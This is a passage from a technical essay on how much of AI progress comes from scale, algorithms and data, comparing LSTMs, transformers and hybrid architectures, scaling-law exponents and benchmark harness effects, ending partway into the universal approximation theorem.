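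Their explanation is that an old part works worse in a new system than it did in the old one. A Model T engine might perform terribly in a modern car because it doesn't fit the parts around it, so testing a modern car by swapping in old parts one at a time would overstate how much each new part contributed. Histories of deep learning that assign a multiplier to each innovation can make the same error.

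Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the factor of 7.9 by rough estimates from the literature for changes they couldn't test: 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is almost 300 times as large.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The improvements to the transformer since 2017 therefore shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. The change from the LSTM to the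 transformer did make the slope steeper, and this counts against the architecture claim.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves compute efficiency by a factor of 352. Splitting compute between model size and data as Hoffmann's team advised, rather than as Kaplan's team advised, contributes another factor of 3.7, and this gain also depends on scale. The other changes they counted contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixtures of experts, for which they took a factor of 2 from the literature. The product is about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it in logarithmic terms. This leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained, which they think could come from data selection, tokenisers, many small innovations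 or errors in their exponents.

Those errors could be large. The transformers in the experiment had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves held fixed at the measured end, making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger would change the total to 485 or 35,860. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at only 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

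The comparison also depends on the LSTM used. It had a single layer because a second one made it worse at every size tested, but that might not hold for much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, yet they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. As a warning, they note that plain gradient descent long seemed inherently inferior for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that left only a very small gap. On the other hand, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from looking further back.

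The widening gap was measured in small models with short inputs, and its direction agrees with the standard account of why LSTMs fell out of use. The figure of 3,360 comes from a scenario, but it shows that one or two scale-dependent changes and a growing budget could produce most of a large measured gain in efficiency, without a long series of inventions.

### Why there is no unique split

If a method helps only at large scale, there is no single way to divide progress between scale and algorithms. Suppose two architectures perform equally well at 10¹⁸ operations, but at 10²⁴ the newer one does as well as the older one would with 10²⁶. Moving from the old architecture at 10¹⁸ to the new one at 10²⁴ then increases effective compute by a factor of 10⁸. Scaling accounts for all of that increase if the architecture changes first, but for only a factor of 10⁶ if the architecture changes last.

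If the laboratory changes the architecture first, nothing improves, and the later growth in compute is credited with all eight tenfold steps. If it expands the budget first, compute is credited with six steps and the new architecture with two. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which would credit the architecture with one step, or 12.5%, but that average is a convention. It can be true both that the gains came from scale and that they were impossible without the new architecture.

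According to Gundlach and colleagues, the measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. If a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a bigger budget, its methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, even though it has invented nothing new. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always about twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. At a fixed 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress might bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would bring in the same period.

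The 42% of effective compute that Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms may therefore be partly a by-product of larger budgets. Supporters of the scale claim are also limited in what they can infer, because those budgets would have produced much less progress without the transformer.

### Better data as a third factor

Neither study separates the effect of better methods from the effect of better training text. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need fewer tokens because it learns more efficiently or because its tokens are better. Better text counts as neither scale nor architecture. The scale claim concerns how much data a model trains on, and filtering a dataset to improve its quality usually makes it smaller.

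Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most algorithmic progress to improvements in data, which he also emphasises in his essay on scaling laws. According to Epoch AI's summary of his case, developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, written by other models and aimed at the tasks that customers care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge grants that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning, new optimisers and changes to the attention mechanism.

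Patel and Han (2026) made the most direct measurement so far in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a representative public dataset. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from a much larger crawl. They trained combinations of recipes and datasets with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Because losses on different datasets aren't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

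Better datasets gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7. In logarithmic terms, about two-thirds of the gain came from data. The product of the two gains, 44, is again different from the joint gain. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

The result probably overstates the importance of data for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and suffer more from bad text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think new recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs. The tests also favoured some kinds of data. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than OpenWebText on questions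 written in ordinary English.

More important for the architecture claim, the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. It shows that data improved more than recipes did after the field had settled on one architecture. Gundlach and colleagues read the literature as showing that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though one study claims a tenfold gain for a newer dataset.

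Synthetic data also makes it harder to separate the effect of better data from that of scale. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. DistilBERT could not exist without BERT's training run, so part of its apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold comes from compute that someone else used earlier.

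### How fast the methods improve

Two analyses from December 2025 tried to extend the estimates to recent models and got very different results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It treated a model's score on a benchmark as an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with both. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

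To separate the effect of compute from everything else, the paper estimates how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same. It bases this estimate on 12 models in Meta's Llama families and credits the remaining improvement to software, meaning algorithms and data together. If the estimate for compute is too low, software gets too much credit. The paper attributes much of the uncertainty in its result to this step, and describes the result as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In an appendix, it tries a simpler method that gives gains from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but calls that method unreliable.

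*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the simpler method. For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least compute, and fits a line through them. The median fall in required compute across score levels is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

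The slopes behind these averages range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. One critic, commenting on the full post, took this spread as a sign that the method doesn't work, and blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. The author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other problems remain. Recent models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, and the method doesn't count the extra compute that reasoning models spend on each answer. The critic's own forecast of the following year's fall, for one level of performance, was about 13-fold, so the two disagreed less about the number than about the evidence for it.

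The MIRI analysis differs from earlier estimates largely because it measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can cheaply reproduce a result that someone has already achieved. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, and they know that the goal is reachable. The claim about scale concerns what advanced the frontier, so it could hold even if the catch-up rate really were 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
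|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small transformers, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including later training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

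*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates that nearly agree, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because another is a guess by Amodei and the third comes from the falling price of running open models.

In an essay, Epoch AI finds the high estimates of yearly efficiency gains hard to reconcile with the visible changes in models. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are recognisably similar. Epoch AI concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods are both important, but that they may not fully explain the estimates.

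### Scores that depend on the surrounding software

The estimates for recent models rest on benchmark scores, which also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. This software made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two results for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard software, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features.

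The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score with the standard software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

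News reports then widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the standard software, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, and more compute, better data or better training could all have contributed to it. The remaining 37 points came with no change to the model's parameters, architecture or training compute. An analysis that looked only at release dates, training compute and the best published scores would count them as algorithmic progress in training.

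### Compute that outsiders cannot count

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears at first to contradict the scale claim. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February of that year. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming, while Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the reception of GPT-4.5 as widely disappointed. (Transformer here is a news site.)

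Epoch AI attributes the difference to training after the text-prediction stage. From about September 2024, new techniques for teaching models to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute previously needed. In Epoch AI's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on text prediction and $2 million on later training could cut the first figure to $20 million and keep the second the same. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments than competitive pressure allowed. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers learned to use the techniques at larger scale.

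GPT-5 therefore shows that a better method can outweigh a larger training run, at least for a time. But Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, not the experiments a laboratory runs to find better methods and datasets. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If those experiments are counted, GPT-5 probably used more compute than its predecessor, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from scale.

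All these figures are outside estimates, some based on press reports. Because developers keep training compute secret, outsiders can't confirm that GPT-5's final run was smaller, or find out how much compute went into the models that generated its synthetic data. Epoch AI says there is too little public information even to work out how fast the compute for later training is growing. The MIRI analysis left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good estimate, although including it might have changed where some of the trend lines began. Researchers such as Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by training every model themselves, but academic budgets limit them to models thousands of times smaller than the ones in dispute.

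## Do different architectures scale differently?

Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM falls further behind a transformer as both grow, but they tested only one pair of designs, at very small sizes. Other researchers have compared newer designs, some at much larger sizes, and disagree about whether changing the architecture alters a scaling law's exponent or only its coefficient. They disagree partly because they set up their comparisons differently.

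### What a fair comparison needs

Two architectures being compared should train on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Researchers must also choose what else to hold equal, and that choice can determine which architecture does better. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) compared models of about 1 billion parameters at Meta, including a transformer and Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, a modern kind of recurrent network. When both trained on 60 billion tokens, the transformer had the lower loss, 2.750 against 2.758. But Mamba does less arithmetic per token on long inputs, so with equal compute it could train on 73 billion tokens. Its loss was then 2.736, lower than the transformer's.

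The best split of compute between model size and training data also depends on the architecture. Bae and colleagues trained models from 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five compute budgets. Transformers did best with about 20 tokens per parameter, while Mamba did best with larger models and less text. Comparing the two at the same ratio would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

Training settings matter almost as much as the designs themselves. In *ArchSpace*, a paper describing a public platform for testing new architectures, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate and batch size. The final losses ranged from 2.488 to 2.512, a spread of 0.024. The gaps between rival designs in recent studies are not much larger, so a researcher who tunes a new design carefully but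 leaves the old one on default settings can make the new one look better when it is not. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because runs with low learning rates were ahead for most of training, but a run with a higher one overtook them when the learning rate came down at the end.

Finally, a comparison needs several scales, because a lead of 0.03 at a single size doesn't show whether the lead is constant, growing or shrinking. ArchSpace's full protocol uses five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each budget, it tests several model sizes, tunes the learning rate and batch size for each, and fits a scaling law to the best results. Few studies are this thorough, because tuning takes a lot of compute. The search for good settings for the 1-billion-parameter model, including a later stage of training on long texts, used about eleven times as much compute as one run with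 the final settings.

### The older case for small differences

In an early study of scaling laws, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness and colleagues (2017) measured how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better model designs had lower error, but the exponent didn't appear to change. The transformer was new at the time, and their language models were all recurrent.

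Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that depth and width hardly matter, but this is weak evidence about other kinds of design. Liu and Gore calculate that the Chinchilla models would do best with a width about 64 times their depth, and that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. Most developers already choose shapes in this range, and comparing several of them shows only that the optimum is broad.

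*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) compared several designs for machine translation. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which reused the results, lists the designs. Three were ordinary translation transformers of different depths, one was a transformer without a separate part for reading the source sentence, and one used a transformer to read the source and an LSTM to write the translation. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper that also reviews such experiments, reports that the data exponents remained stable. However, all of these designs included a transformer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without one.

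In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Bachmann and colleagues trained plain multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Nothing in this design treats neighbouring pixels as related. With enough scale, the network correctly classified about 95% of the small images in CIFAR-10, but only about 58% of those in a relabelled version of ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published accuracy of vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, at similar compute, and the best reached 90.4%.

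The convolutional result shows that two strong designs can perform equally well on a familiar test. It doesn't compare scaling exponents, and it relies on transformer results that other teams obtained under somewhat different conditions. The perceptrons show that scale can make up for a lot of missing structure, but they remain weak on ImageNet, and it is unclear whether more scale would fix that or how much they would need.

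### When the slope changes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared ten language model architectures, including several transformer variants, and found that the best one changed with scale. Wang confirms in his review that the scaling curves depended on the architecture even though pretraining was matched. Curves with the same exponent and floor never cross, so the change in rank suggests that the architectures differed in at least one of these, unless some had poorly chosen settings at some sizes.

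The clearest evidence for different exponents comes from physics. A neural force field is a network that predicts the forces on the atoms in a molecule from their positions. When the molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it and otherwise stay the same. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples of molecules in many orientations, whereas an *equivariant* network is built so that rotating the input always rotates the output.

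Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, found that equivariant networks, which have rotational symmetry built in, have better scaling exponents than ordinary ones. According to Wang, this holds for parameters, data and compute. The advantage of building in the symmetry therefore grows with scale, whereas if Sutton's lesson applied here, we would expect it to shrink. The result fits better with Amodei's 2023 list of factors, which includes symmetries. It may not carry over to language, though, because rotational symmetry is an exact law of nature and nobody knows of a comparably exact rule for English.

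Wang describes another experiment that shows the same effect in artificial languages. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) generated text from a hierarchy of rules that combine small groups of symbols into larger ones. A convolutional network's structure suits this task better than a transformer's because its later layers combine the outputs of small detectors in a similar hierarchy. Its loss fell faster with scale than the transformer's. The researchers also used internal measurements to track how the networks learned the levels of the hierarchy.

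### Models that mix attention and recurrence

The largest recent comparisons concern hybrids, which use attention in some layers and a recurrent mechanism in the others. Attention can look up any earlier token exactly, but its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer uses a fixed amount of memory, so it has to compress earlier text.

Bae and colleagues tested two ways of combining attention with Mamba. One alternates attention layers with Mamba layers, and the other also runs the two side by side within a few layers. At equal compute, the alternating hybrid reached a loss of 2.716 and the side-by-side hybrid 2.709, compared with 2.736 for pure Mamba and 2.750 for the transformer. The hybrids also did better on a set of short tests, with average scores of 54.0 and 54.9 against the transformer's 52.0.

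These gaps are small compared with the effect of turning each model into a mixture of experts, which lowered the loss by 0.08 to 0.09 for every design. The arrangement of layers also mattered. A hybrid with attention at the very start did worse than a model made of only one kind of layer.

The study also shows why loss alone isn't enough to compare architectures. With equal compute, pure Mamba had a lower loss than the transformer. But after further training on summarising long government reports, it scored 13.1 against the transformer's 20.6, and on a set of trivia questions it scored 36.5 against 51.9. Its memory seems to have been good enough to predict most words but not to retrieve particular facts from a long text. The hybrids came close to the transformer on both tasks.

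Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI ran a larger-scale comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started with Olmo 3, a transformer in which three out of four layers can attend only to recent tokens, and replaced those layers with a recurrent mechanism called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a fixed-size table of numbers. For each token, the layer partly erases the value stored under a certain key and writes a new one there. This memory takes about 1 megabyte per layer, compared with 16 megabytes for the layer it replaces.

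The resulting model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, the exam-style test. The two models were closely matched in setup, but the hybrid had slightly more parameters and a few different settings. After the first stage of training, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions, but worse at programming (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering. After a second stage, it was ahead in all four areas.

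To find out what had changed in the scaling law, Merrill and colleagues trained three designs (transformer, hybrid and pure Gated DeltaNet) at seven sizes from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss after five different amounts of text, which gave 35 points per design. The data and the optimiser settings were the same for all three. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each design:

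| | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 |

These differences are within the statistical uncertainty. When the researchers set all the exponents to 0.22 and fitted only the other constants, the data coefficient was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. At that exponent, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reduce its data term to the same value. The parameter coefficients and the floors were too close to tell apart.

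This supports the middle reading, in which architecture affects the resources a model needs, but the result comes partly from the method. When all designs share an exponent, any real difference in slope has to show up in the other constants. The free fits can't settle whether the slopes differ, because 35 points over this range don't determine five constants precisely.

### A comparison with tuned settings

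Merrill and colleagues gave every design the same optimiser settings, which may have suited one better than another. In ArchSpace, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by separately tuning two designs as baselines for future proposals. One follows Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and combines Gated DeltaNet with full attention in every fourth layer. The other follows Olmo 3. The table gives each design's lowest loss at each budget. The last column uses these losses to estimate what multiple of the budget the Olmo 3 design would need to match the hybrid's loss.

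| Compute (operations) | Hybrid (Qwen3.5 design) | Transformer (Olmo 3 design) | Gap | Compute needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.474 | 3.517 | 0.043 | 1.24 times |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.255 | 3.298 | 0.042 | 1.27 times |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.035 | 3.084 | 0.049 | 1.36 times |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.877 | 2.908 | 0.032 | 1.26 times |
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 2.713 | 2.747 | 0.034 | 1.32 times |

The estimates assume that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between neighbouring budgets. For the last row, the next point is a single larger run at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

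The hybrid's advantage is about 1.3-fold throughout, with no clear trend. If the two exponents differed as much as the 0.15 and 0.17 in the earlier worked example, the advantage would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 over this hundredfold range. The LSTM's handicap more than tripled within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Hybrids and transformers therefore seem to have nearly the same exponent, at least up to 10²⁰ operations.

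The table can't show how much of the advantage comes from recurrence, because the two designs also differ in how they encode positions, where they normalise and how their full-attention layers work. Some recurrent mechanisms also help more than others. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a hybrid with Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, beat the transformer on a set of easy benchmarks at most sizes but fell behind it at 1 billion parameters. At that size, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet did best.

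### Why the exponents might be fixed

There are several theories of where the exponents come from. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguish two situations. In one, the network's size is fixed while the amount of data, D, grows, or D is fixed while the network gets wider. The network's predictions then approach those it would make with unlimited data or width. The remaining difference is mostly random variation that shrinks in proportion to 1/D or 1/width, so the exponent is 1 whatever the architecture or the data.

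Large language models usually have too few examples or parameters to capture all the detail in the data. Bahri and colleagues picture the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, where d is the number of independent ways examples can vary. A network divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions requires twice as many regions on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The scaling exponent is therefore proportional to 1/d. For a network that approximates the target function with flat pieces, it is about 4/d.

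Here the data mainly determine the exponent. In experiments, switching to another collection of images or adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, but merging categories into coarser ones did not. Small networks trained to imitate another network followed the 4/d rule. The pattern was less clear for standard image collections, where researchers have to estimate d.

This theory also suggests how an architecture could change the exponent. A molecule can rotate in three independent ways. If the data vary in 16 ways and three of them are rotations, an equivariant network has 13 left to learn. By the 4/d rule, its exponent would be 0.31 instead of 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the force-field result can fit a theory that derives exponents from data.

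Liu and Gore trace the exponents of language models to three features of the models themselves.

- *Training time.* The network's last step, which produces the probabilities, is called softmax. As the model becomes more certain of the right token, the error signal that drives learning fades, and progress slows. This part of the loss falls with the cube root of training time, and approximately with the cube root of the number of tokens.
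- *Width.* A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere with one another. Interference adds a loss in proportion to 1/width.
- *Depth.* The layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel, much as averaging more measurements gives a better estimate. The loss from this source is proportional to 1/depth.

The familiar exponents can be calculated. The number of parameters, N, grows with width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows with the cube of the width, so the loss from limited size falls as 1/N^(1/3). The loss from a limited amount of data, D, falls as 1/D^(1/3). If N and D grow in equal proportion as compute, C, increases, each grows with the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6).

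Liu and Gore show that this formula fits the published losses of the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. The original and corrected data exponents for Chinchilla lie on either side of one-third. The fit is less conclusive for Pythia's width and depth, because the family covers a small range of sizes. Merrill and colleagues' exponents are all between 0.18 and 0.25, well below one-third.

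That mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, and they left insufficiently trained Chinchilla models out of their fit. The same reservation applies to the LSTM result, which comes from very small models. But limiting the formula to large models also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since controlled comparisons of architectures mostly use small ones.

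Liu and Gore leave open the possibility that another architecture could do better. They describe a simplified network in which each layer continues the computation of the one before along a smooth path. The loss from limited depth would then fall as the inverse cube of the depth. They find that current language models don't work this way, but they hope that closer study will reveal designs with better exponents. Their claim that architecture changes only the coefficients therefore applies to designs that share the three mechanisms.

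Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for a fixed exponent that is similar to Beren's. They treat predicting text as many separate tasks, which a model learns in order from common to rare. The exponent then depends on how quickly the tasks become rarer. Architecture matters because some tasks have a compact solution in one design and not in another. A network without a compact solution can still memorise the common cases, but this takes more parameters and examples. This raises the coefficients, and it also raises the floor if memorisation never works as well as the compact solution.

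This conclusion assumes that a task's difficulty for a design is unrelated to its rarity. A design that had trouble mainly with rare tasks would keep up at first and fall behind later. There is also some evidence against the explanation. When Merrill and colleagues removed a feature of Gated DeltaNet that is supposed to let it solve a wider range of problems, the hybrid's loss fell with scale almost exactly as before. They acknowledge that something else about the mechanism, such as more stable training, might explain its advantage.

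### Why they might vary

Wang's *Coupled Scaling* analyzes how loss scales when architectures learn things in different orders. It treats the target of learning as a list of independent components, ranked by how much each contributes to the loss. Any components that an architecture cannot learn set the floor on its loss. The scaling exponent depends on how soon the system learns the rest.

Suppose each component's importance is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.6. If a system learns the components in order, one for each unit of resources, its reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.6. Another system may skip an important component early on while it learns many less important ones. If it has learned components 1, 2, 4 and 6, its unbroken run from the top contains only two components. Wang proves that if this run grows as the fourth root of resources, the exponent can lie anywhere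 from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on what the system learns beyond the gap. Both systems eventually learn every component they can, so their losses can level off at the same floor.

The theory predicts that one design could have a better exponent than another on one task and a worse exponent on a second, if each design learns the important parts of a different task sooner. A fixed exponent would rule this out. The physics and artificial-grammar results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the researchers didn't measure in advance what each network would learn first. Wang proposes such a test, beginning with small networks. He has shown mathematically that exponents can differ, but no one has yet run the test, so how often they differ is still unknown.

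The theories therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and Gore would expect nearly equal exponents for a transformer and a hybrid with the same softmax, similar layers and overlapping representations. Wang would expect the same if the two learn the important parts of language at similar rates. They would disagree about two designs that share Liu and Gore's three mechanisms but learn in very different orders. Nobody has published a matched comparison of two such designs at large scale.

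### How far to trust a fitted exponent

A curve can fit all the available measurements and still have the wrong exponent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted five curves to the error rate of a vision transformer that learned from up to 500 million images. The exponents ranged from 0.24 to 0.40, yet the curves almost coincided. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fit best, but the one with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the results when the model went on to see between one and two billion images. Ten times the data would cut the reducible error by 42% if the exponent were 0.24 and by 60% if it were 0.40. This uncertainty within a single architecture is larger than most of the differences researchers report between architectures.

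Small models or datasets may not yet follow a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe an early stage in which a network hardly does better than guessing, then a stage of rapid improvement, and only then the steady decline in error that a power law describes. They recommend judging a fit by how well it predicts larger runs left out of it. They also found that larger image models tended to have better exponents than smaller ones of the same family, so two designs can appear to scale differently because one model was bigger.

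ArchSpace passes this kind of test fairly well. Its fitted laws predicted the losses of four larger runs, with up to about ten times the compute, to within 0.5%. The choice of formula matters at this precision. The additive Chinchilla formula missed the best measured losses by 0.5 to 0.6% on average, or about 0.015 to 0.02 at these scales, which is up to half the gap between the two designs. A formula that links the size and data terms, as *Skaling* proposes, missed them by only 0.1%.

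Olmo Hybrid used the additive formula, which is a reason for caution about its projections. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and about 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. They also project that the hybrid's compute savings will keep growing as the target loss falls. But their free fits imply that the transformer's reducible loss falls slightly faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.115 against the hybrid's 0.111. The savings can then keep growing only if the hybrid's fitted loss floor is lower, and the researchers find no clear evidence that it is. At 10²² operations, they project that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

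The full-size models partly support the projections. The fitted laws predicted the final losses of the two 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. For a transformer with 32 billion parameters, though, the error was 1.7%, or about 0.034, almost as large as the projected difference between the designs. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid's advantage was measured, but the conclusion that this advantage grows with size depends on the fit.

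### Whether the studies measure the same thing

Many of the conflicting results concern different quantities. Hestness's and Bansal's teams measured how fast error falls with more data. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast loss falls with more compute, which also depends on how well each design uses parameters. Smith's team compared accuracy at similar compute, and Tay's team compared rankings. A design can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the free fits for Olmo Hybrid, for example, pure Gated DeltaNet has the best exponent for data and the worst for parameters, although neither difference is statistically reliable.

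The studies also cover different kinds of architectural change. The hybrids keep some full attention, and the scaling studies that compare them with transformers used ordinary training text. Their advantage looks like a lower coefficient, equivalent to perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times the resources. The effects are larger, and the exponent seems to change, when a design lacks something the task requires, such as direct access to earlier text in the LSTM or the rules of rotation in an ordinary force field. This pattern fits the middle reading for designs that already suit the task, but it means the architecture claim depends heavily on what counts as a "reasonable architecture". A transformer is a reasonable design for English, but it was the slower learner in Cagnetta's artificial language.

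Designs that seem to scale alike could still have slightly different exponents. If two exponents were 0.150 and 0.155, the better design's advantage would grow by only about 17% across ArchSpace's five budgets, and the scatter in the results could easily hide that. With a further millionfold increase in compute, the advantage would grow by another 60%.

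## What an architecture can and cannot compute

Scaling studies compare architectures only at the sizes researchers have trained. Theorems about what networks can compute can cover every size, so they offer a different test of the architecture claim. The best-known of these theorems seems to support the claim.

### The universal approximation theorem

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), George Cybenko proved that a network with one middle layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Take a function f of several inputs, each between 0 and 1, and choose any permitted error ε above zero. Then some number of units m, with some setting of the parameters, gives

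|f(x) − (c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ))| < ε

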